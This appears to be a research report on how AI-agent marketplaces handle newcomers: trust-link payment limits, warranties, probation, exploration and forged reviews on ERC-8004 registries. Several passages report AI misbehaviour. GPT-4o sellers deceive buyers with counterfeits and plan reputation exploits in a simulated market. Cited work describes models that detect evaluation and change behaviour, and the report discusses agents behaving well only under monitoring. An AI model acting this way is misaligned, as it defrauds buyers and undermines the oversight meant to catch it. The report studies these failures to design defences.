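A newly registered buyer has no links of its own, so it makes its first purchase through a root. If it buys a $15 job from M, M receives the money immediately, and the system reserves the root's $15 link so that no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

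- Positive feedback frees the reserved $15 and adds a new $15 link from the buyer to M.
- Neutral feedback frees the $15 and adds nothing. The same happens if the buyer leaves no feedback before the deadline.
- Negative feedback permanently destroys the $15 of capacity.

Later payments can pass through several links. The buyer's software looks for a route, and the system accepts the payment only if every link on the route has enough free capacity. The system then reserves the amount on each link, and negative feedback destroys the reserved amount on all of them.

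### Why extra identities do not raise the limit

Suppose M is a fraudster. Besides its $15 link from the root, it has a $10 link from an honest agent, H, for which it once did a $10 job properly. M also creates 10,000 Sybil identities and gives itself a large link to each:

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Root to M | $15 |
| H to M | $10 |
| Honest buyer B to H | $40 |
| M to each Sybil identity | $1,000 |

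B wants to buy from one of the Sybil identities. The only route runs from B through H and M to that identity, and the link from H to M limits it to $10. After B has paid $10, that link has no free capacity, so B can't buy from any of the other 9,999 identities. New buyers can risk another $15 on M through the root.

Honest agents can therefore have at most $25 at risk with M and its Sybil identities combined. Every route from an honest agent to this group must use one of the two links into M, and M can't enlarge those links by adding identities. Praise from its Sybil identities doesn't help, because it only creates links from them to M.

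If M cheats on both the $10 and $15 purchases and the buyers report it, both links into M disappear. B's link to H also shrinks from $40 to $30, because B's payment went through that link. H therefore loses some of B's trust for having trusted M, a penalty that EigenTrust lacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested this limit on a network of 1,055 owners of registered agents and 1,628 links, built from the owners' Ethereum payments to one another from late January to early August 2026. They marked five groups of owners as dishonest and added between 1 and 10,000 Sybil identities to each. The amount at risk stayed equal to the capacity of the links into the group, however many identities were added. Under two simpler policies, which set payment limits by the number or total value of positive reviews, 10,000 identities could receive 10,000 times as much as one.

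The test confirms that the software enforces the limit, but that result follows from the design. The researchers also chose simpler policies that give each new identity its own allowance. No real fraudster attacked the system, and the network relied on the optimistic assumption that every past payment left the buyer satisfied.

At the Ethereum prices that Zhang and colleagues used, processing a payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. At those prices, registering and buying a first link would cost a provider about $0.06 to $0.28 on top of the entry fee. These amounts are small for a $15 job but would exceed the price of a one-cent data request.

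The network also blocked many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 possible purchases, each worth at most about $12, between owners connected by a chain of links. Even with the most generous limits on the length and number of routes, only half went through. Most of the others failed because the links had too little capacity. On a denser artificial network with 8,192 agents, every payment went through, so the problem may fade as a market grows. A young market, where most agents are newcomers, has the fewest links.

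### How a fraudster could get around AgentValve

M can raise its limit by behaving well. Each job that satisfies an honest buyer adds its price to the amount at risk, so after twenty $15 jobs, M could have $315 at risk instead of $15. M can then cheat everyone at once. The $15 fee does little to deter this, and M also got paid for the twenty honest jobs. AgentValve makes a fraudster do real work first, but the temptation to cheat still grows with an agent's reputation.

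Missing feedback is a more serious weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system limits how much is at risk at any one time, not total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system treats the missing feedback as neutral and M can use the same capacity again. Suppose buyers notice 30% of frauds and otherwise leave no feedback. M can steal $15 an average of 3.3 times before a complaint destroys the link, for a total of $50 on a $15 fee. If buyers who haven't noticed leave positive feedback instead, M's limit rises with each theft. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice, but it would tie up capacity that honest agents need.

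Roots and their budgets control entry. Zhang and colleagues assume that roots are honest, but they suggest destroying the fees because a dishonest root that received them could secretly refund its friends, giving them free links. Budgets also limit how many newcomers can join. If a root can grant $1,500 a month and each newcomer buys $15 of that, only 100 can join through it each month. An established agent could register 100 identities, spend $1,500 and shut out new competitors until the next month.

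A competitor can also attack an individual newcomer by registering as a new buyer, purchasing a $15 job from the honest newcomer and leaving negative feedback. The newcomer keeps the $15 but loses its only link, so it has to pay another fee to continue. Established providers can survive this more easily because they have other links. Zhang and colleagues prove that each dollar a dishonest buyer pays to honest agents can destroy only a limited amount of capacity between honest agents. But if routes can be up to 16 links long, that limit is $15 per dollar.

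### Warranties in a simulated market

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether warranties reduce cheating when AI agents are both the buyers and the sellers. In their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran each version of the market five times.

Sellers chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and could describe either kind as high quality. The platform fixed the prices. Buyers saw the description, the price and the seller's past ratings, but learned the true quality only after buying. Ratings appeared after a delay, so buyers saw none in the first period and every seller was effectively a newcomer.

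In one version of the market, sellers could also offer a warranty that their description was accurate, backed by $8 if they described the goods as high quality. A buyer who then received low-quality goods could pay $1 to challenge the warranty and collect the $8.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, described honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, described honestly | $1 | $1 |
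| Low quality described as high, no successful challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality described as high, successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

Without warranties, sellers profit most from counterfeits, meaning low-quality goods described as high quality. With a warranty, a counterfeit earns $6 minus $8 times the chance $p$ of a challenge. Lei and colleagues calculate that honest high-quality goods earn more when $6 - 8p < 4$, which means $p$ is above 25%.

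That threshold compares one item with another, but low-quality goods are cheaper to make. A seller has $18 a round for production, enough for nine low-quality items at $2 each. The most profitable honest choice is four high-quality items at $4 each and one low-quality item, which earn $17. Nine warranted counterfeits earn $54 - 72p, where p is the chance of a challenge, so they are less profitable only if p is above 51%.

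The average results per run were much better with warranties:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With warranties, counterfeits fell from 13% of sales to 3%. The number of counterfeits varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5 without warranties and 9.4 with them.

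The reason cheating fell is less clear. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, including products advertised as high quality without a warranty. A seller that cared only about profit would have kept selling counterfeits without a warranty and never paid the $8. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this. GPT-4o may have reacted to the explanation of warranties in its instructions instead of calculating what was most profitable. The results therefore show that the option of a warranty changed these sellers' behaviour, but not that the threat of losing money was the reason.

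Detection is also unusually easy in the simulation, because every buyer learns the true quality after the purchase. A warranty would be much less effective against hidden misconduct, such as copying client data.

### What the sellers said they would do

In the market without warranties, Lei and colleagues also interviewed every seller in each round about ways to exploit the rating system. The researchers did not add the answers to the sellers' memory. In 43.4% of the interviews, sellers chose to exploit the period when buyers couldn't see their history. In 63.4%, they chose to abandon a bad record and return under a new identity. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close, sellers chose low quality every time.

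These figures probably overstate what sellers would have planned on their own, because the questions were leading. For the initial period, one of the two answers was "Exploit: Sell Low Quality to maximize early capital while buyers are blind." The other was to sell high quality and make a strong first impression. Neither answer let sellers offer low-quality goods and describe them honestly. The question about returning under a new identity included the premise that the seller had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not that was true.

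The sellers' actions are better evidence. They re-entered with a fresh reputation an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. They also made an average of 48.2 low-quality goods in the first round, compared with 10 to 13 in later rounds. Some of these goods were honestly described, so the first-round peak does not prove that sellers were exploiting the lack of ratings.

The amount of cheating is uncertain too. The ratings-only market had 131.6 counterfeit listings per run in the interview results, but 45.8 in the comparison with warranties.

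### When warranties made little difference

In a further set of runs, Lei and colleagues let sellers talk to one another and posted a message about financial pressure in their channel at the start:

| Message | Counterfeits, ratings only | Counterfeits, ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees are rising | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors are cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

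Warranties made almost no difference to cheating when sellers read a message about a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that warranties work less well when competition squeezes profits. But the platform still fixed all prices, so the message didn't reduce sellers' profits. With five runs and standard deviations of about 7, the difference between 9.8 and 8.0 could easily be due to chance.

Even without warranties, cheating in these runs was far below the 45.8 of the first comparison. But sellers could talk to one another in these runs and not in the first comparison, so the difference does not show that pressure made them more honest.

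All of these results come from GPT-4o, which is an old model as of late 2026. Newer models may be better at noticing that counterfeits still sell without a warranty, or more reluctant to deceive buyers, so the size of the effect may differ for them. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warranties also reduced cheating by language-model sellers facing human buyers, which gives some support for the direction of the effect.

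### Do deposits favour rich entrants over good ones?

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents start with no assets of their own, so a system that demands collateral would leave them without credit. It proposes that agents put their reputation at risk instead. That could help an established agent, but a newly registered one has no reputation to lose.

In practice, the principal would pay the deposit, and good principals aren't always rich. A student who has built an excellent agent may not have $208 to spare, while a fraudster who plans to steal $500 may be willing to risk it. A deposit that principals lose only if their agent misbehaves also doesn't separate excellent agents from mediocre ones, since the principals of both expect to get it back.

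Under the payoffs in TruthMarketTwin, a shortage of money can push an honest seller towards worse goods. Suppose buyers refuse high-quality claims without a warranty, and a seller has to pay for both production and deposits out of its $18. Each warranted high-quality item ties up $12, so the seller can afford only one, along with three low-quality items, for a profit of $7. Nine low-quality items, honestly labelled, would earn $9. If someone else funded the deposits, the same seller could make four high-quality items and one low-quality item and earn $17. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of warranties depends on how sellers finance them.

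Lower limits on first jobs reduce the problem. In the deposit table above, an agent that handles $7 a period needs a deposit of at most $10, even with weak monitoring. AgentValve lets a newcomer choose a small fee and a small limit. Low limits help less when even the smallest job is large, such as auditing a contract that holds millions of dollars.

A sponsor, such as an earlier client or a development platform, could also pay the deposit. The sponsor would be risking its own money, so it would have a reason to check the agent first, which makes sponsorship more credible than a free reference. A principal could sponsor its own Sybil identities, but it would still lose the money if they cheated. The main drawback is that sponsors may support only people they already know, so an outsider with a good agent could find it hard to enter.

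Insurance replaces a large deposit with a smaller payment that the newcomer doesn't get back. Suppose 10% of newcomers are bad, and each would steal the $990 at risk in a job. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $99 per job. That is much less than a $990 deposit, but still too much if the buyer stands to gain only $10. For a job with $10 at risk, the premium would be $1. If good agents find the premium too high and leave, the share of bad ones rises and the insurer has to charge even more. Insurance compensates the victim but doesn't punish the fraudster unless the insurer knows who the principal is and can recover the money.

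A marketplace can also protect buyers itself. Lei and colleagues cite a 2016 eBay study by Hui, Saeedi and colleagues as evidence that externally enforced buyer protection can leave a market better off than ratings alone. A marketplace that guarantees purchases from newcomers takes on the risk that their deposits would otherwise cover, so it has a financial reason to monitor their first jobs.

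## Getting the first monitored jobs

A newcomer can pay an entry fee, leave a deposit and pass every test, and still find no client. The fee that Zhang and colleagues propose, for instance, gives a newcomer its first payment limit but doesn't guarantee that anyone will hire it. If newcomers' starting scores are too low for anyone to hire them, the good ones earn nothing, buyers keep using worse or more expensive agents, and the registry never gets the evidence it needs to correct those scores.

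Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, studied the same problem among human workers. Hiring an inexperienced worker reveals the worker's ability. If that information is public, the worker benefits because other firms can hire them with more confidence, but the first firm bears the risk. Unless workers can compensate firms for taking that risk, firms will hire too few newcomers.

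To measure the effect of a first job, Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave them public evaluations, some detailed and some coarse. Getting the job substantially improved workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further. Random selection matters because workers whom firms pick for themselves probably looked more promising to begin with. Workers in both evaluation groups had done a job, so the extra benefit of a detailed evaluation came from the information available to other employers, not from practice. A registry that records only "job completed" would help a new agent less than one that also records what somebody checked and how well the agent did.

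### What carries over to agents

Agent registries with public records have the same problem. But Pallais's argument applies when newcomers can't compensate whoever hires them, and agents often can. An agent whose computing costs are a few cents can work for free or even pay its first client. First jobs that are cheap and harmless may therefore be less scarce for agents than for people. But free work doesn't protect a buyer who would have to give the agent access to an account holding $990.

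The evaluations in the experiment also came from an employer who could judge the work. An agent's clients often can't detect hidden misconduct, so a first job provides evidence of honesty only if someone monitors it.

Random hiring would be harder to run in an open registry. Most registrations are placeholders, and a programme that offered paid first jobs would give principals a reason to register more identities. If a registry gave out 952 jobs at $10 each and one principal owned half of the eligible identities, that principal would collect about $4,760. Agents do have one advantage, because buyers can learn something about a hundred agents from one trial if the registry can verify that they all run the same software.

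### Dividing jobs between a newcomer and an established agent

A marketplace that assigns jobs can deliberately give some to newcomers, which statisticians call exploration. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes the trade-off for an app store that chooses which ads to show. Trying ads for new apps wastes some ad space, but never trying them risks missing good advertisers permanently.

The app store uses Thompson sampling, which builds on the beta distributions from the scoring formulas. For each job, the software draws one random success rate from each agent's distribution, hires the agent with the highest draw, and adds the outcome to that agent's record. An agent with a long record gets nearly the same draw every time, while a newcomer's draws vary widely, so the newcomer sometimes gets the job even if its average is lower.

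Take the agent with 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones, which scored 0.90 with a base rate of 0.9 and a prior weight of 2. It competes with a newcomer for which every success rate is equally likely, so the newcomer scores 0.50. The newcomer's chance of getting the first job is then exactly 1 minus the established agent's score, or 10%. If the established agent's record stays the same, the newcomer's chance changes as follows:

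| Newcomer's record | Chance of getting the next job |
|---|---|
| No jobs | 10% |
| 1 good | 19% |
| 5 good | 43% |
| 10 good | 61% |
| 1 bad | 1.4% |

Thompson sampling divides the jobs among agents, and a good newcomer's share grows as it builds a record. Ranking by the upper bound would send every job to the agent with the highest bound.

The first share depends heavily on the starting distribution. If the newcomer also starts at 0.90 with a prior weight of 2, its chance of getting the first job is 70%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describe the same problem with thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise a game, and warn that a starting estimate of 50% is far too high where most new items rarely succeed. If the best existing thumbnail succeeds 5% of the time, a new one that starts from the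 uniform distribution wins about 95% of the draws. Large platforms often update their records only every two to eight hours, so a poor thumbnail can keep that share until the next update. The app store avoids this by starting new ads at an average quality of 0.1, using a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9. Against an ad with a known quality of 0.15, a new ad then wins 23% of the draws, compared with 85% from the uniform distribution.

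Zhao and colleagues let the operator choose the newcomer's first share, $\varepsilon$, and work backwards to a starting distribution. If the current best item has $n$ observations, the newcomer's draw $X$ comes from

$$X \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(nrq,\; nr(1-q)\bigr), \qquad \text{with } q \text{ chosen so that } P(X > Y) = \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is the draw for the best item, $q$ is the newcomer's starting average and $r$ sets how firmly the software holds to it. Approximating both distributions with bell curves turns the condition into a quadratic equation for $q$.

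In a 20-day experiment on a gaming platform, the method reduced what Zhao and colleagues call regretted impressions by 21%. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the existing system discarded all data on the old thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, and some of the gain may come from keeping that data. In their simulation, the new item was deliberately bad, with a success rate of 1% against 5% to 9% for the others, which favored rules that rarely showed it. The new method's best version had 8,798 successes, and the uniform start had 8,034. A much simpler rule, which forced 3% of traffic to the new item for one update period, had 8,762.

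An agent marketplace would face longer delays. Suppose it places 100 jobs a day, incidents take two months to enter the record, and a newcomer gets 10% of the jobs. The newcomer will have done about 600 jobs before an incident can lower its share. An operator can prevent this by limiting the number of jobs a newcomer has with results still uncertain.

Newcomers' combined share of jobs also depends on how many there are. One newcomer with a uniform start gets 10% of the first jobs in this example, but ten together get 58% and a hundred get 98%. One principal could register all hundred. The operator should therefore reserve a fixed share of jobs for newcomers as a group and, where it knows who the principals are, divide that share among them instead of among identities. If a marketplace with 1,000 jobs a month reserves 10% and gives each newcomer ten jobs, ten newcomers a month get a trial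 before they compete on their records.

### Who pays for the bad trials

A platform that shows a poor thumbnail loses some clicks and learns something it can use itself. In an agent market, the client who gets a bad newcomer bears the loss, while later clients benefit from the information. If the newcomer turns out well, its principal also benefits.

Suppose a good job is worth $10 to the buyer and a bad one costs the buyer $10. The established agent succeeds in 90% of jobs and newcomers succeed in 60% on average, so giving a job to a newcomer instead costs the buyer an average of $6. Suppose also that one newcomer in ten would succeed in 97% of jobs. Giving ten newcomers ten jobs each then costs buyers $600 and finds one agent that is worth $1.40 more per job than the established one. If ten jobs are enough to recognise that agent and it charges the same price, the trials pay for themselves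 after about 430 further jobs. They are therefore worth running in a market that places thousands of jobs, but not for a buyer with only fifty.

Systems that leave the first step to buyers depend on someone accepting this loss. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a marketplace reputation system based on who has paid whom. In this system, a newly listed provider stays unrated until at least one buyer with an overlapping payment history uses it.

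The marketplace could instead pay clients $6 for each trial job, funded by a small charge on all sales, which spreads the cost over the buyers who benefit from the information. Alternatively, the newcomer could offer a $6 discount, which a principal with a good agent can recover from later jobs. A fraudster planning a large theft can afford the discount too, so the marketplace still needs a limit on what the newcomer can take. In either case, the marketplace should tell clients that the agent is on trial and let them refuse. It can then pick trial jobs at random from the clients who agree, so that newcomers don't get only the easy ones.

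### Probation step by step

Exploration controls how often a newcomer works, and probation limits the damage it can do on each job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls this graduated authority. Agents that have earned little trust work under value caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. The paper distinguishes an agent's reputation, which is its public record, from the trust that a particular client requires for a particular task. An agent could therefore finish probation for translation and still be on probation for payments.

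Tomašev and colleagues did not test their framework, and they leave the numbers open. Their principles and the earlier arithmetic suggest a procedure like this:

1. Start the newcomer on jobs that someone can check and undo. Drafting an email qualifies, but sending one or deleting a database does not.
2. Limit the possible loss as well as the price. The agent gets access only to what the job requires, and only until the job ends. If it passes part of the job to another agent, it may pass on only the permissions that this part needs.
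3. Monitor every job, including how the agent did it. A correct result does not show that the agent kept the client's data private.
4. Raise the limit when monitored jobs turn out well, and only then.
5. After a suspected incident, suspend the agent's permissions at once, including those it has passed on. Then investigate, and either demote the agent or restore them.

Suppose the operator sets the limit to keep the average loss to at most $1 per job, even if the agent's incident rate is as high as its record allows. With a detection probability of 30%, the rule of three puts the highest rate compatible with $n$ clean monitored jobs at about $10/n$, so the limit is $n/10$ dollars. Because an incident rate can't exceed 100%, a newcomer with no monitored jobs can begin with $1 jobs. It qualifies for $10 jobs after 100 clean ones, $100 jobs after 1,000, and access to the account holding $990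 after 9,900. This rule is strict because most agents' true rates will be well below the bound. An operator with a reliable base rate for newcomers could raise limits faster.

Step 5 needs to allow for some bad luck. An agent that causes an incident in one job out of 1,000 has a 26% chance of at least one recorded incident in 1,000 monitored jobs. Sending it back to the start would penalise an agent whose incident rate is a tenth of the 1% limit. After one recorded incident, the usual 5% convention requires about 1,580 monitored jobs instead of 1,000 to put the bound at 1%, so a minor mistake could extend probation by about 580 jobs. Theft would justify a full demotion because it is evidence of intent. But demoting an agent below the newcomer level achieves little where new identities are easy to obtain.

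Quick suspension also conflicts with fairness. Tomašev and colleagues recommend automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's permissions when its reputation suddenly drops. They also list the threat of reputation sabotage, in which a client falsely reports a failure to hurt a competitor. A rival could trigger a newcomer's circuit breaker with one false report, because the newcomer has few other reports to offset it. If permissions are suspended first and the record is changed only after an investigation, a falsely accused newcomer loses only time.

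Operators of mail and network filters have treated newcomers this way for years. According to DomainTools' *Introduction to Reputation Systems* (2015), systems often consider new internet addresses and domains guilty until proven innocent. An address loses its good score as soon as a sensor detects unwanted traffic from it, and regains it slowly. If its owner stops using it for a while, the system receives no good traffic to replace the bad. An agent's demotion should likewise end after enough new clean jobs, not after a waiting period. The precedent has limits, because a busy mail server can generate thousands of observations a day, while many agents will do only a few jobs.

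### How long probation takes

To put the bound on an agent's incident rate at 1% when monitoring catches 30% of incidents, the agent needs about 1,000 clean monitored jobs. At ten jobs a day this takes 100 days, and at one a day it takes nearly three years. Other targets lead to very different periods:

| Highest incident rate allowed | Detection probability | Clean monitored jobs | At ten a day | At one a day |
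|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 200 | 20 days | 7 months |
| 1% | 90% | 333 | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1% | 30% | 1,000 | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 0.1% | 30% | 10,000 | 2.7 years | 27 years |

These figures assume that someone monitors every job. If monitoring covers only one job in ten, the agent needs ten times as many jobs. The count should also exclude jobs so recent that an incident might not have surfaced yet. If incidents take two months to surface, a 100-day probation becomes 160 days.

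A probation of several years is of little use for an AI agent, because its owner will probably replace the underlying model before the probation ends. The operator can shorten the probation by pooling the records of verified copies. Ten copies that each do one job a day complete 1,000 jobs in 100 days. Alternatively, the operator can keep the agent on low limits indefinitely, which may be acceptable if it only does small jobs.

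Better monitoring is the other way to shorten probation, and it may not cost more overall. Raising the detection probability from 30% to 90% reduces the required jobs from 1,000 to 333, so if each check costs three times as much, the total cost stays about the same. Probation also ends sooner, and fewer clients are exposed to an unproven agent.

The total cost of monitoring can still be large compared with the value of the jobs. If each check costs $2, monitoring 1,000 jobs costs $2,000. Tomašev and colleagues note that for simple, low-stakes tasks, contracts and verification can cost more than the task is worth. This would often be true of the $1 jobs at the start of probation, so somebody has to subsidise the monitoring. A marketplace has more reason to pay than the newcomer's first clients do, because it can use the evidence in every later sale.

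### Clean small jobs before a large theft

An agent can complete probation honestly and cheat once the stakes rise, even if it never planned to. In one example from the restart model by Gatta and colleagues, the agent does better by staying honest until it handles about $45 of business a period, and does better by cheating above that. A probation of $10 jobs would give this agent a spotless and accurate record, but that record would not show how the agent behaves with $100.

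Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. When Lei and colleagues interviewed GPT-4o sellers, 23.2% of answers favoured exploiting "value imbalance", which means earning good ratings on cheap sales and then cheating on expensive ones. But prices in that market ranged only from $3 to $8, so sellers had little to gain by waiting for a bigger sale. The interviews therefore provide almost no evidence about markets where one job is worth a thousand times another.

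Heavy monitoring can make the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which language models, under controlled conditions, detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. An agent can easily recognise a $1 job with every step logged as probation. If monitoring then drops to one job in ten, an agent that behaves well only under observation has access to more money and is less likely to get caught. Unannounced checks on larger jobs after probation are therefore more informative than further checks on small ones.

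The limit should also depend on the size of the jobs in the record. Under the formula above, an agent could do 9,900 one-dollar jobs and then get access to $990. If only jobs worth at least half the current limit counted, the agent would have to handle about $495 honestly before anyone trusted it with $990. DomainTools lists a drastic change in the volume or type of traffic among the common inputs to a mail filter's score. A marketplace could likewise inspect the first job that is much larger than an agent's usual work before it releases the payment. This would delay honest agents each time they moved up to larger jobs.

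Gradual increases don't help when there are no jobs between small ones and a very large one. An agent that has handled thousands of $500 jobs well has never had access to $50,000 at once. Its record doesn't cover the larger job, so the client needs a deposit, insurance or a principal it can sue.

### Identities registered early and left to age

Probation also fails if the system counts time instead of work. A principal can register a hundred agents today, leave them idle for two years and then present them as long-established. ERC-8004 numbers agents in order of registration, so a buyer can easily see which are old, but a low number shows only that someone paid for a registration long ago.

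Suppose probation lasts 100 days whether or not the agent works, and a fraudster uses up one identity a month. Keeping four spare identities in probation is enough for a continuous supply, and at $1 each they cost $4. If probation instead requires 1,000 clean monitored jobs, the fraudster has to complete about 33 a day to have a replacement ready each month, and monitoring might expose the fraudster during any of them.

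DomainTools lists a domain's age and the date traffic from it was first observed as separate inputs. Agent registries could make the same distinction by showing the date of the first monitored job next to the registration date. An idle identity would then stay in Agent A's position however old it was. The registration date still has some use, since a minimum age stops a cheat with no spare identities from returning the same day.

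Counting jobs does not stop an owner from taking several identities through probation at the same time. A human seller would have to do the work for each account, but an agent's owner can run copies and collect the fees from all of them. The registry can make this harder by applying one limit to all of a verified owner's agents. If five agents on probation share a $10 limit, their owner can't use them together to put $50 of other people's money at risk.

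## Forged first reviews

An agent's owner can skip probation by posing as a satisfied client and reviewing the agent from a spare wallet. ERC-8004's ban on reviewing one's own agent doesn't cover a new wallet that the owner has just funded.

A forged review helps a newcomer far more than it helps an established agent. It makes up most or all of the newcomer's record, and the newcomer no longer counts as unknown, which may be all that a buyer's software checks.

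Suppose an agent's genuine clients rate it 60 out of 100 on average, and its principal adds one fake rating of 100. With $n$ genuine ratings, the plain mean rises by $40/(n+1)$ points. The beta formula moves less, because it starts with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one. (A rating of 60 counts here as 0.6 of a good outcome and 0.4 of a bad one.)

| Genuine ratings | Plain mean, before and after | Beta formula, before and after |
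|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, then 100 | 50.0, then 66.7 |
| 1 | 60.0, then 80.0 | 53.3, then 65.0 |
| 5 | 60.0, then 66.7 | 57.1, then 62.5 |
| 20 | 60.0, then 61.9 | 59.1, then 60.9 |
| 100 | 60.0, then 60.4 | 59.8, then 60.2 |

The principal needs one fake rating to raise the plain mean to 90 if the agent has no genuine ratings, 15 if it has five, and 300 if it has a hundred.

All this assumes that the software ignores ratings outside the range from 0 to 100. The ERC-8004 contract accepts positive and negative numbers as large as $10^{38}$, so even a long record doesn't protect an agent if the software averages every entry. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one entry of about −155,000 would reduce the score of the most-reviewed agent in their data, which has 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, to 0.

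One recommended defense is to replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean. This protects the scores of established agents, since adding one fake rating of 100 to five genuine 60s leaves the median at 60. It does nothing for an agent with no genuine ratings, because the fake rating is the median. With one genuine rating of 60, the fake rating raises the median to 80, the same as the mean.

In the earlier restart example, a principal who uses a believable forged record to skip the newcomer stage avoids losing $40 in earnings. Forgery also removes most of the deterrent against whitewashing, because restarting after a fraud then costs little more than the $1 price of a new identity, instead of $41.

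Rivals can forge bad reviews just as easily. A newcomer whose only rating is a fake 0 out of 100 needs nine perfect ratings to reach an average of 90, and few buyers will hire it in the meantime.

### Feedback on three blockchains

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback entry in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from their launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May 2026.

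| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
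| Median cost of pushing an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract describes the agents in the second row as having a "live" service endpoint, an address where other software can reach them. But agents only had to list a service in their registration file to be counted, so the share that actually work may be lower.

The cost in the last row is the transaction fee for a single entry. Where ratings appear to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each chain needs one more rating of 100 to pass 90, and 68% to 88% of agents need five or fewer. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of the fake rating.

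Very little of the feedback includes evidence that the reviewer was a client. At least 98.7% of entries on each chain have neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. Requiring a payment proof wouldn't help unless somebody checked it, because reviewers can write anything in that field. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the entries that claim a payment proof and the same share of the entries without any evidence.

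### How the study flags reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues trace the first funding of each reviewer's wallet back to its origin and group reviewers who share the same one. They also connect groups across chains when the same address appears on more than one chain.

Some of these groups are hard to explain as independent clients. On BNB Smart Chain, a single funder funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 entries about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all feedback on the chain. The reviewers gave a score of 70 in 73% of these entries. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The researchers had to trace this group separately because the flagging rule ignores contracts as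 funders, so it can miss coordinated reviewers.

Checking for a shared funding source can also flag honest reviews. Many people withdraw their first funds from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same wallet, so two strangers who use that exchange could look like a coordinated pair. An employer that funds its staff's wallets, or an app that gives new users a small starting balance, would create the same pattern. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes accidental matches more likely. Xiong and colleagues exclude contracts but don't say whether they exclude exchange wallets, and they give no error rate.

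Coordinated feedback may be true. For example, a monitoring company could post honest uptime checks from 20 wallets. A buyer should then count the 20 wallets as one reviewer rather than discard the checks.

Two other findings from Base don't depend on who funded whom. First, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests, usually in digital dollars. These reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Other reviewers may have paid in another way or used a free service. Second, 11,800 of the rated agents, or 41%, had no link to a registration file at the end of the study, so a client could hardly have used the registry to find out what they offered or how to reach them.

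The exact share of coordinated reviewers is therefore uncertain, but most feedback on Base probably did not come from paying clients. The case is weaker on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the feedback, but they concentrated on agents that a buyer might hire. Of the rated agents on Ethereum with a valid file and a listed service, 81% had flagged feedback, compared with 26% of all rated agents there. Where these agents also had other feedback, the flagged entries raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points.

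Among agents on BNB Smart Chain that also had other feedback, flagged entries lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. This could be sabotage, but it may only reflect the largest group's habit of giving a 70.

### Scores without observations

Across the three chains, 34,461 agents had feedback. Removing the flagged entries leaves 6,036 agents with feedback, or 3.5% of all registered agents. The other 28,425 have a score but may be no better observed than Agent A or Agent C. If half of these agents turned out to have genuine feedback, 41% of rated agents would still have none.

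Because first reviews can be forged, a buyer can't assume that an agent with a score has a track record. If an operator averages newcomers' first ratings to estimate the base rate for how well they do, the result will mostly reflect what coordinated reviewers chose to write.

The registries have grown a great deal since May. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey with data up to 1 September 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 chains and 505,567 feedback entries from 21,872 addresses. One address wrote all the feedback on the Gnosis chain.

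If the two studies count in the same way, registrations on BNB Smart Chain more than tripled after mid-May, from 90,145 to 324,450, while feedback entries rose only from 29,444 to 29,626. The number of addresses submitting feedback rose from 76 to 108. Nearly all of the chain's new agents therefore received no reviews. On Base, registrations grew by about 60%, and feedback nearly quadrupled to around 460,000 entries.

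Shen and colleagues argue that feedback controlled by so few addresses offers no more assurance than an empty registry. That goes slightly too far, because one reliable monitor could write every entry on a chain and still be useful. But a buyer would have to know who the monitor was and how it worked, which an address alone doesn't show.

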